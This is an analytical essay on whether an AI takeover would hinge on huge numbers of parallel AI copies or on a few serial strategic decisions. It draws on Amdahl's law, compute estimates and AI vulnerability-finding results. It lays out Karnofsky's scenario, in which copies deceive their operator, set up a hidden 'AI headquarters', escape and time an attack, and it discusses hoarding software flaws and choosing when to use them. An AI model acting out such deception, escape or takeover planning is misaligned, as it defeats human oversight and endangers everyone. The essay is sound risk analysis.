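# Does seizing a strategic advantage take mass parallel labor or a few strategic judgments?

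## What it means for work to be parallel or serial

Some people who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence worry that AI systems could one day take power over human societies, for themselves or for whoever controls them. Part of their worry is that a company can run many copies, or instances, of a trained AI model at once, each doing a separate job. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes millions of copies working at ten to a hundred times human speed and dividing software, cyber operations, research, relationship building and statecraft among themselves. He thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to try.

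Suppose a million such copies are carrying out a plan to gain power. The plan requires earning money, finding flaws in other people's software and winning supporters, as well as deciding which rival to confront, whom to trust and when to move. More copies will pretty clearly bring in more money, but it is much less clear that they will improve the decision about when to move. If the plan's success depends entirely on that decision, a million copies may do little better than a hundred.

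The goal here is a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in power large enough that its holder could dominate all rivals if it chose to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. An AI could do catastrophic damage without such an advantage, for instance in an attack that also destroyed the AI.

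How large a lead must be to be decisive depends on the rivals. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter led by KatjaGrace (2014), participants argued about whether the United States could have dominated the world just after it built the atomic bomb. One thought it could have, by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replacing the bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be good enough now. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough, whereas *Against racing to AGI* (2025)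 doubts that any single step in capability would be enough. A very advanced system might dominate rivals who have today's AI but fail against rivals only slightly behind.

### Dividing a job

Computer scientists call work embarrassingly parallel when it splits into pieces that need almost no communication between them. Rendering an animated film is a standard example, because each computer can draw its own frames without needing results from the others. Brooks (1975) gives the examples of reaping wheat and picking cotton in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects. Twice as many workers can bring in the harvest in half the time.

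In serial work, each step depends on the result of the one before it. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned.

Most jobs are harder to divide among workers than harvesting a wheat field but easier to divide than a pregnancy. A company can design every part of a smartphone, which no employee could do alone, because the job breaks down into many human-sized pieces (AISafety.info, *Are corporations superintelligent*). But fitting the pieces together takes extra work, which Brooks divides into training each new worker and communication among workers. If every pair must coordinate, n workers make n(n−1)/2 pairs: three pairs for three workers, six for four, and about 500 billion for a million. A well-run organization wouldn't have everyone talk to everyone, so the last figure illustrates bad design more than it predicts how much coordination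 a million workers would need.

AI copies avoid much of this. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge and context, without years of schooling, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once. There is still a limit to how much adding workers can speed up a project. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

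Those rounds form what project managers call a critical path, which is the longest chain of dependent steps and sets the shortest possible completion time. Kelley and Walker (1959) worked out the method in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* for engineering projects at the chemical company DuPont. Builders of a house, for example, must put up the forms before they pour the concrete. If the forms and the pouring take two days, the concrete needs seven days to harden and the carpenters then need ten to put up the frame, the chain takes nineteen days. Windows that are ordered at the start, take twelve days to arrive and aren't needed until the frame is up can come a week late without delaying the house, but each extra day spent on the concrete delays the house by a day.

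Extra carpenters help up to a point. Suppose there are enough to frame the house in two days. The main chain then takes eleven days, which is less than the wait for the windows, so the windows now determine when the house is finished, and adding more carpenters won't finish it sooner. Kelley and Walker also gave each job a "crash duration", the shortest time it can take regardless of how much money or labor is added.

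### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967, Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, estimated the limit in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. He estimated that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing were for data housekeeping, which seemed inherently sequential. A special-purpose design might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. The housekeeping alone would then limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

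Amdahl gave no formula. Later writers condensed the argument into one, and it now goes by the name of Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

S is the speedup, N is the number of workers, and p is the share of a single worker's time spent on work that can be divided. If one worker does the whole job in one unit of time, the serial part takes 1 − p regardless of N, and the rest takes p/N when N workers share it equally. The speedup is the old time divided by the new, so S = 1/((1 − p) + p/N). As N grows, p/N approaches zero, so S can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

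| Workers (N) | Speedup at p = 0.95 | Speedup at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 91.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 100.0 |

At p = 0.95, the first hundred workers give a speedup of about 17, and the next 999,900 add about 3. With a million workers, cutting the serial part from 5% to 1% would raise the speedup from about 20 to about 100.

The formula assumes identical workers and a fixed split between the serial and parallel parts, as *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) notes. Copies of one AI model are about as identical as workers can be. The fixed split is harder to accept, because people find ways to reorganize work. In Trammell's factory, a sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once instead of one at a time. The formula also leaves out the time workers spend coordinating, so it gives an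 upper bound on the speedup, and *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents stay below it.

The serial part can also run faster than human speed. Amdahl himself concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves about as much. *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side are only a bit faster than one. If AI copies think fifty times faster than people, they can finish a chain of thought in one day that would take a person fifty. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the parts of a plan that wait on a factory, a court or an election, a limit Amodei acknowledges.

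A different objection came from John Gustafson at Sandia National Laboratories. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for physics simulations whose serial share was 0.4% to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula with those shares gives only about 110 to 200. The reason for the gap is that people who get a bigger machine seldom run the old problem on it. They use a finer grid or simulate more steps, and nearly all of the added work is divisible, while loading the program takes as long as before. So Gustafson held the running time fixed and let the job grow:

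S = s′ + p′N

Here s′ and p′ are the serial and parallel shares of the running time on the parallel machine. With s′ = 0.05 and a million workers, the speedup S is about 950,000. Amdahl's formula, also with a 5% serial share, gave 20.

Both figures are right because they use five percent of different totals. Suppose a million workers finish a job in 100 hours, including 5 hours of serial work. One worker alone would need 5 hours for the serial part and 95 million for the rest, so the serial part is about one nineteen-millionth of the time for one worker. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives 950,000. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* gives the same explanation, that Gustafson takes the serial percentage from the total time with all the processors running.

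The value of the million copies depends on whether their job can grow. Earning money probably can, since more copies can serve more customers, but deciding when to confront a rival does not become a bigger job when more workers are available. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, draws a similar distinction for people who work with AI agents, where Gustafson's reply holds for routine tasks and Amdahl's limit holds for the parts that need fresh judgment. Liang's model assumes a human supplies that judgment and excludes AI systems that pursue their own goals, so it doesn't show how much of a takeover plan would be routine for the AI. Trammell adds that the extra workers need different useful things to do, since a second copy of the same blueprint is worth nothing.

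### Work, time and outcome

Arguments about AI and power often conflate three quantities. The divisible share is how much of the work can be split among workers acting in parallel. The serial share is how much of the elapsed time goes to steps that must happen one after another. The outcome share is how much the chance of winning changes when labor or judgment alone gets better or worse.

The divisible share of a plan's labor and the serial share of its elapsed time can both be close to 100%. A plan might take a single worker 10,000 hours, with 9,900 spent on tasks that others could share and 100 on a chain of decisions. The work is 99% divisible. With 99 workers, the shared tasks take 100 hours and the decisions another 100, so half of the elapsed time is serial. With a million workers, the shared tasks take about 36 seconds, and the decisions take up nearly all of the elapsed time. Two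 people may therefore agree about the plan even if one calls it 99% parallel and the other calls it almost wholly serial.

Neither number gives the outcome share. An oil company's drilling crews might put in 99% of the hours on a well, and the geologists who choose the site the other 1%. If the site has no oil, a bigger crew only finishes a dry well sooner. Suppose the site has a 30% chance of having oil, and the crew has a 90% chance of drilling to the necessary depth. The company then strikes oil 27% of the time. A better crew, with a 99% chance of reaching that depth, raises this to about 30%. Better geologists, who choose a site with a 60% chance of having oil, raise it from 27% to 54%, so the larger gain comes from the 1% of the work that wasn't divided among many people.

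These numbers are invented, and others would reverse the result. If 95% of sites have oil and the rigs fail four times in five, the company succeeds 19% of the time. Perfect geologists would raise that rate by one percentage point, while rigs that failed only three times in five would double it. So neither counting hours nor noticing that somebody made an important-looking decision is enough to find the outcome share.

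The quality of each step matters more in a long chain of dependent steps. Liang calculates that if each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 36.6% of the time, and at 95% per step, only 0.6%. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. These figures hold if steps fail independently and nobody catches an error before it does harm, so they are too low for a plan with room for second tries. Extra copies might help by checking for errors, provided they don't all miss the same ones.

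Labor can sometimes replace judgment. An oil company with enough rigs could drill every plot and do without geologists. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) expects something similar in research, where it may be worthwhile to run an AI system whose chance of success per attempt is a tiny fraction of a good human team's. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, ten thousand independent attempts will almost certainly include a success. But this works only if failures do little harm. If the government closes the whole oil field after the first dry hole, a hundred rigs are no more useful than one, and the outcome depends on the choice of the first site. That choice is then a strategic judgment, because it fixes many later choices and is hard or impossible to reverse.

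Good judgment can also replace some labor. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum discussion of AI forecasts, grants that choosing experiments very well can partly make up for running them slowly, though the slowest step can still delay the whole process.

Conquests, coups and wars rarely come with figures like these, but we can estimate the same quantities by asking three questions. The first is which work the participants could divide. Marching, supplying, bribing and printing leaflets count if separate groups could do them without waiting for each other. The second is which decisions the rest of the work depended on. One way to tell is to suppose that a leader had chosen otherwise and ask how much of everyone else's work would have lost its value. The third is whether more labor could have made up for worse judgment, or better judgment for less labor.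 This is the hardest to answer because it concerns things that did not happen, such as whether twice the soldiers would have rescued a badly timed attack, or whether a better commander would have won with half as many. The most useful evidence comes from cases where similar forces tried the same thing under different leaders, or where one leader tried it again with a larger force.

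## The argument that large numbers of AI workers are enough

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that humanity could lose to AIs that are only about as capable as people, if there are enough of them and they work together. He also shares the worry that Bostrom and others had mostly focused on, that an AI far more intelligent than any person could out-plan its opponents and invent weapons they couldn't counter.

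Karnofsky takes the motive for granted and asks whether an attack would succeed. He starts with an AI system that can do any job a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so when training ends, its developer has enough chips to run an enormous number of copies. The copies can earn money as software engineers, scientists or traders. That money buys or rents more chips, which run more copies, and some of the copies look for ways to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky thinks they could end up with an economy at least as big as the human one.

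People could still switch off the servers, so the copies would need property of their own, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might persuade, pay or threaten people into renting buildings and servers for them, so that the headquarters officially belongs to humans. They might also work on their own projects while deceiving the company that runs them into thinking its servers were busy with the company's projects. From a safe base they could develop weapons, or break into enough of the world's computers to disable everyone else's equipment. He thinks restricting human-level AI to a few machines might not prevent this, because a single escaped copy could find more servers and start the process again.

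### Three hundred million copies

Karnofsky took his numbers from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing human-level AI would need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing that went into training could then run copies for a total of

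10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for a year. If the training run took six months, the same chips could run 600 million copies at once, but those copies would use up the same amount of computing in six months. Three hundred million workers would be over a hundred times the US armed forces, reserves included, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

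The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computing power used for training to the computing power needed to run each copy, and both figures are uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using that central estimate with the same training run would give 30 million copies instead of 300 million. However, he picked his figures to fit human-level AI arriving around 2036, and he notes that a later date would mean more copies.

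Both numbers have changed since then. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, and larger training runs leave more chips available to run copies afterward. The computing needed to run each copy is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many FLOP match an hour of human thought.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by counting tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5's output equal to that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 often needed more tokens than a person would. On a set of software tasks, it used between 100,000 and a million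 tokens for an hour of human work, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing power for running models at about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each copy, that would be enough to run about 1.2 million copies, which is within the range but well below the middle.

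Hardware has grown a lot since 2025. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips manufacturers can build from 2025 through 2027, given the supply of memory, could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. So the hardware for Karnofsky's hundreds of millions may exist years before 2036.

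However, those are the whole world's new chips, and his argument is about a single developer. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of its computing power. That is as much thinking as 50 million people could do, and the extra speed would also help with serial work. But Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, so a developer that wanted hundreds of millions of copies for its own plans would have to turn away paying customers.

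### The cost of running a copy

In late 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. At its highest setting, it cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post published soon afterwards, argues that Karnofsky's scenario becomes much less plausible if the first human-level AIs are this expensive to run.

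Toby Ord makes the point more generally in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. A developer can improve a model's answers by training a larger model or by using more computing power on each task. If it uses a hundred times as much per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once, which would reduce the 300 million copies in Karnofsky's calculation to 3 million. Ord adds that the first human-level systems might even cost more than human workers. Copies that cost more to run than they earn can't pay for more chips, so the cycle of earning and reinvestment would not start.

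Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied to the forum post that a company need not keep paying these costs. It can have the expensive model solve many problems, discard the dead ends and train a new model on what remains, which then finds similar answers with much less searching. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in roughly this way. It searched through many continuations before each move, trained its neural network to predict the moves the search chose, and repeated the process with the improved network. The final network played very well even with little search.

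Price data have mostly supported Gwern's claim. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold per year. Epoch AI's more recent measurements, on five other tests, show a thirteenfold fall per year since 2023. At these rates, a task that cost $3,000 would cost between $18 and $120 two years later. By late 2025, GPT-5 could do some debugging jobs for $1 to $10 that took a software engineer an hour and cost an employer $50 to $100.

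These falling prices don't fully answer Ord, because his point is about the first human-level systems, and new systems tend to be expensive. But they suggest how long such systems would stay too expensive to run in large numbers. If the first one cost a hundred times too much to be worth running at that scale, prices falling thirteenfold a year would close the gap in under two years, and prices falling fivefold a year would close it in about three. That delay could still matter, because it would give governments and researchers time to study the system while few copies existed.

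Gwern's method also works best when a computer can check the answers, as it can in mathematics and programming. Others in the discussion asked where the training signal would come from for tasks without a checkable answer. Deciding when to confront a rival is such a task, so the cost of good strategic judgment may fall more slowly than the cost of good code.

### Ability first, numbers soon after

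Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think people worry too much about the number of copies. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that the hard part is getting a computer to do something at all. Only the most expensive computers could once recognize speech or draw three-dimensional graphics in real time, but within a few years ordinary ones could as well. A company can also copy a trained AI onto every machine it has. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, the month of its release. (This is a count of running sessions. A session can work around the clock and write faster than a person thinks, so it may do the work of many people.)

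They conclude that once the first AI exists that could take over with a million copies, a million copies of it will soon be running. The price data support this if "soon" can mean two or three years. They also expect AIs to use human factories, computers and laboratories until they can build their own, so the copies would not have to build an industrial base first.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, who would win depends little on the number of copies and mostly on what each copy can do, because an AI able to win would soon have all the copies it needed. They treat ability as one thing, which makes sense for the AI they have in mind, since it would surpass people at everything. But Karnofsky's human-level copies might be excellent programmers and traders and still be poor judges of when to act.

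### Finding work for the copies

Earning money is easier to divide among the copies than other work that could bring them power, though finding software flaws and persuading people may divide well too. It is less clear that the world could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use within a year. A new drug or machine needs prototypes, tests, approval from regulators, a factory and buyers. Copies that trade in financial markets would compete with one another for the same profits. A company that had employed ten thousand people would have to find and supervise work for hundreds of millions of copies.

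Some of this work is already moving to AI. In a 2026 survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five US workers said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. The argument might also hold with far fewer AI copies than Karnofsky supposed, since ten million skilled workers working on one plan would still be an extraordinary labor force.

There is a deeper limit, which is that labor alone doesn't produce much. Trammell points out that if we double everything that goes into making goods, including land, machines and materials as well as labor, we can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same things twice. Doubling only the labor carries no such guarantee. Economists often describe this with a formula known as constant elasticity of substitution:

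Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, L is labor and K is everything that doesn't grow with the number of copies, such as power stations, factories and physical work. All three start at 1. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the two inputs are interchangeable, and when ρ is negative each is of limited use without the other.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in AI research, where L is researchers' labor, K is computing power and ρ is −0.2. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and Y approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. Forethought likewise gets a limit of about 30 times the current pace of progress. Ten times as much labor raises Y to 2.8, a thousand times as much to about 10, and a million times as much to about 24.

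A limit of 32 wouldn't make the copies harmless, because a group whose output grew even tenfold while its rivals stood still would be in a very strong position. But small changes in ρ can change the limit a great deal. At ρ = −0.5, it falls from 32 to 4. An economy full of AI workers has never existed, so any value of ρ for it is partly a guess. K also wouldn't stay fixed for long, because the copies would help to build factories and robots, so output would also depend on how fast they could build them.

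Tom Davidson of Forethought quantifies this argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Suppose one company had a monopoly on the most advanced AI and so controlled nearly all of the world's effective mental labor. The rest of the world would still own about $400 trillion of machines, buildings and other physical capital. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double only about once a year at first. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it would therefore have less than $2 trillion after nine months, and by then a competitor might have broken its monopoly. If the capital doubled every month instead, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson considers it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. In a later note to the post, he calls it somewhat more plausible because AI might first improve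 very quickly through software research alone.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

A country starts with a much larger share of the world's factories than a company does. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility of a second "Great Divergence", like the one in which industrializing countries pulled away from the rest of the world. Davidson asks whether the leading country could go further and gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone.

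Under ordinary exponential growth it could not. If two countries both grow at 3% a year, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio forever. Davidson thinks growth would speed up once AI and robots could do nearly all work, because a country could then turn output into more workers, who would produce more output. (Most economists, as Davidson acknowledges, don't expect a significant acceleration.) In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size, and its output at time t is

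Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant that sets the speed of growth. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40. The larger one's output would become infinite at time 1/(60k). Halfway to that moment, it has grown to 120 and the smaller one to 60, so the larger country's share has risen from 60% to 67%. At 90% of the way, the outputs are 600 and 100, and at 99% the larger country has 98% of the total. Real output can't become infinite, so growth would have to slow at some point, but by then the smaller country's share might be negligible.

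Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the other three quarters traded with one another, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The US might reach that share by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if US output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US would have about 70% of the total. The US and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would hurt at first, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but an economy that doubled every year or faster would soon make up the loss.

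Davidson is most troubled by the objection that other countries can copy what the leader invents. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology. Advanced AI might spread even more easily, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the US, and American AI companies would profit by serving them. If German factories used American AI to learn how to build robots, those robots and the ones they went on to build would be in Germany.

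In a forum discussion of Davidson's post, one commenter replied that secrets would become easier to keep once AIs did the research, because there would be no human employees to leak them. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The point about secrecy seems right for leaks from inside a laboratory, but using AI researchers does less to stop foreigners from taking apart a robot they have bought. A country could refuse to sell its robots abroad, but it would then lose much of the income that was supposed to make it grow.

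### Who decides what the copies do

Such a refusal would go against the interests of the country's own companies, so Davidson thinks outgrowing the world would take a large and well-coordinated effort. This could happen if a small group seized the government and had obedient AIs run it. Somebody would then have to decide which technologies to withhold, which allies to keep in the bloc, and how far to push before a rival went to war. Allies would have reason to be nervous, because once a bloc with 51% of the world's output had left the other 49% behind, it could split again in the same way. Davidson leaves out military intervention to study the economics, but a country planning to outgrow the world would have to consider it.

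Karnofsky doesn't say who makes such decisions either. This matters a good deal unless one accepts what AI researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption, that a group can copy whatever strategy works best for others and so gain influence roughly in proportion to its resources. In his scenario, the AI copies mostly behave themselves while they wait for an opportunity to overpower humanity, as a discontented population avoids revolting until it sees a real chance of success. He suggests that the copies could email each other, but he doesn't explain which of them would recognize the opportunity or how they would get the others to agree. If a few thousand moved a month too early, people might shut down the main data centers while nearly all the other copies were still running there.

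## Finding software flaws and persuading people at scale

The AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario would have to break into computers and win people over, as well as earn money. Writers on AI takeover often describe hacking and persuasion as embarrassingly parallel, since copies can examine different programs or talk to different people without waiting for one another.

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), security technologist Bruce Schneier lists four things AI may change about hacking: speed, scale (how much happens at once), scope (how many kinds of system or task it covers) and sophistication (how difficult or unexpected the methods are). Running more copies of an AI mostly adds scale, so it helps most when scale is the main limit on the work.

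### Searching a thousand programs

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was used to find flaws. The model first ranks a program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each is to contain an interesting flaw. Each copy of the model then gets a different file and a short request to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, guesses what might be wrong, runs the program to test the guess, and writes a report if it finds a flaw. Another copy reads the reports and filters out trivial ones.

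Each run works on one file independently of the others, and combining the results takes little more than adding reports to a list. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. They found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found, among other things, a 16-year-old flaw that years of automated testing had missed.

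This works because checking a report is cheap. Suppose that ten of a thousand reports are right and the others merely look right. If an expert needs a day to check each one, the search has produced a thousand days of work. But Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for errors in how programs use memory, and a standard tool detects these when the program runs. An earlier Claude model had sent 112 such reports to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all 112 were real. With a tool like that, copies can guess freely, because wrong guesses cost only computing time. (No such tool can test a plan for gaining power.)

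Judging how severe a flaw is is harder to automate. In an early check, outside experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a later, larger check of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved one of those ratings. By then Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and had 23,019 candidate flaws of all severities.

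### How the returns fall

Sending more copies to the same place soon stops helping. If each run has a chance p of finding a particular flaw, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, a hundred runs find it 63% of the time and three hundred find it 95% of the time. Another seven hundred add less than five percentage points. Giving each copy its own file avoids much of this waste, though later copies get files that are less likely to contain a flaw. The search can then move on to other programs, so Gustafson's reply to Amdahl, that the job grows with the number of workers, applies fairly well here.

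The formula also shows that more runs don't help when p is zero. If a model can't recognize a certain kind of flaw, it will miss it in a million runs. Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, released only months earlier, on turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks, in a test that left out some of the browser's defenses. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. They also ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus got no higher than the third level, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the top level, complete control of the program, on ten programs. Ninety times as many runs of Opus might have matched the Firefox result, but the second test gives little reason to think that more runs would have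 reached the top level.

A different model may be worth more than many extra copies of the same one. The maintainer of radare2, a program for analyzing software, had already fixed the flaws that an OpenAI security tool found early in 2026. That autumn, Anthropic's scanner sent 372 more reports. The maintainer, who writes as pancake, tested them all and found no false alarms (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*). Some of the difference may come from better instructions or changes to the code, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two models.

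### From a list of flaws to an attack

Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. By late May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the number of candidate flaws at over 29,000, of which people had been able to review about 6,000.

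VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical count by a security company, found 37,966 candidate flaws in Anthropic's public records on November 2, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates and 15 fixes in the previous two months. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) had already called the small number of patches odd and criticized the company for withholding details. However, KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the same figures, points out that the public records omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck also traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed.

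The quality of the reports also seems to vary by project. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports didn't describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. A program can misbehave as a report describes without giving an attacker anything useful, so the number of reported flaws probably overstates how much an attacker could do with them.

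An attacker could skip much of the work that slows defenders down, such as writing patches and waiting for volunteers, and for some purposes would need only one usable flaw. It would still have to turn that flaw into an attack, which is more serial work because each step may rely on access gained in the previous one. But this work can be quick. Mythos Preview took less than a day, and under $2,000, to build one attack that combined several flaws, and other copies could work on other attacks at the same time.

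The copies can't each decide when to use the flaws they find, because an attack may reveal the flaw behind it, and defenders who study one break-in may block a hundred others. Waiting is risky too. Between September and November, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first, although a change in record-keeping could explain some of the rise. If VulnCheck is right, a secret collection of flaws loses value every month. Someone, or some procedure that all the copies follow, has to choose the targets and timing for the whole collection.

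### Idle machines and new ideas

Two events in autumn 2026 show the difference between adding scale and having a better idea. Both involved cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private.

RSA, a common encryption method, is secure only as long as nobody can find the two prime numbers multiplied to make a much larger number. Researchers test its strength by trying to factor published challenge numbers. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, reported that Eric Lu factored one with 862 binary digits on September 3. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, a number with 896 binary digits. Weis (2026) gives the two factors in *RSA-896*, and anyone can check them by multiplying.

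Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, the chips that also run AI models. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so on average roughly 1,100 chips were running at once. Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that these chips were otherwise idle. A job can use spare time on scattered machines only if it divides into pieces that can stop and start without holding up the others.

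Most of the work of factoring a large number can be split among many machines. In the usual method, the number field sieve, machines search separate ranges for numbers with useful properties. The results are then combined into an enormous system of equations, and solving it requires much more communication between machines. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Factorization of RSA-250*, reported that the search took about nine-tenths of the computing for their factorization, which was the record until September.

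Scale alone doesn't go much further, though. The number field sieve's running time for a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, breaking RSA-2048, a commonly used key size, would take around 35 billion times as much computing as breaking RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years. A billion GPUs would need about a thousand years, so breaking it much sooner would require a better method.

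In July, Anthropic had published two attacks that did rest on new methods. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), each cost about $100,000 in computing. Neither threatened a system in use. The first attack was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that experts had reviewed for two years. Several copies of Mythos Preview worked for 60 hours, with occasional advice from a researcher, and found a hidden symmetry in the scheme's mathematics. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of an attack from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. One copy had considered the key idea and rejected it as infeasible. A second copy made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. So having another copy did help to find an idea, although this exchange involved far fewer than a million copies.

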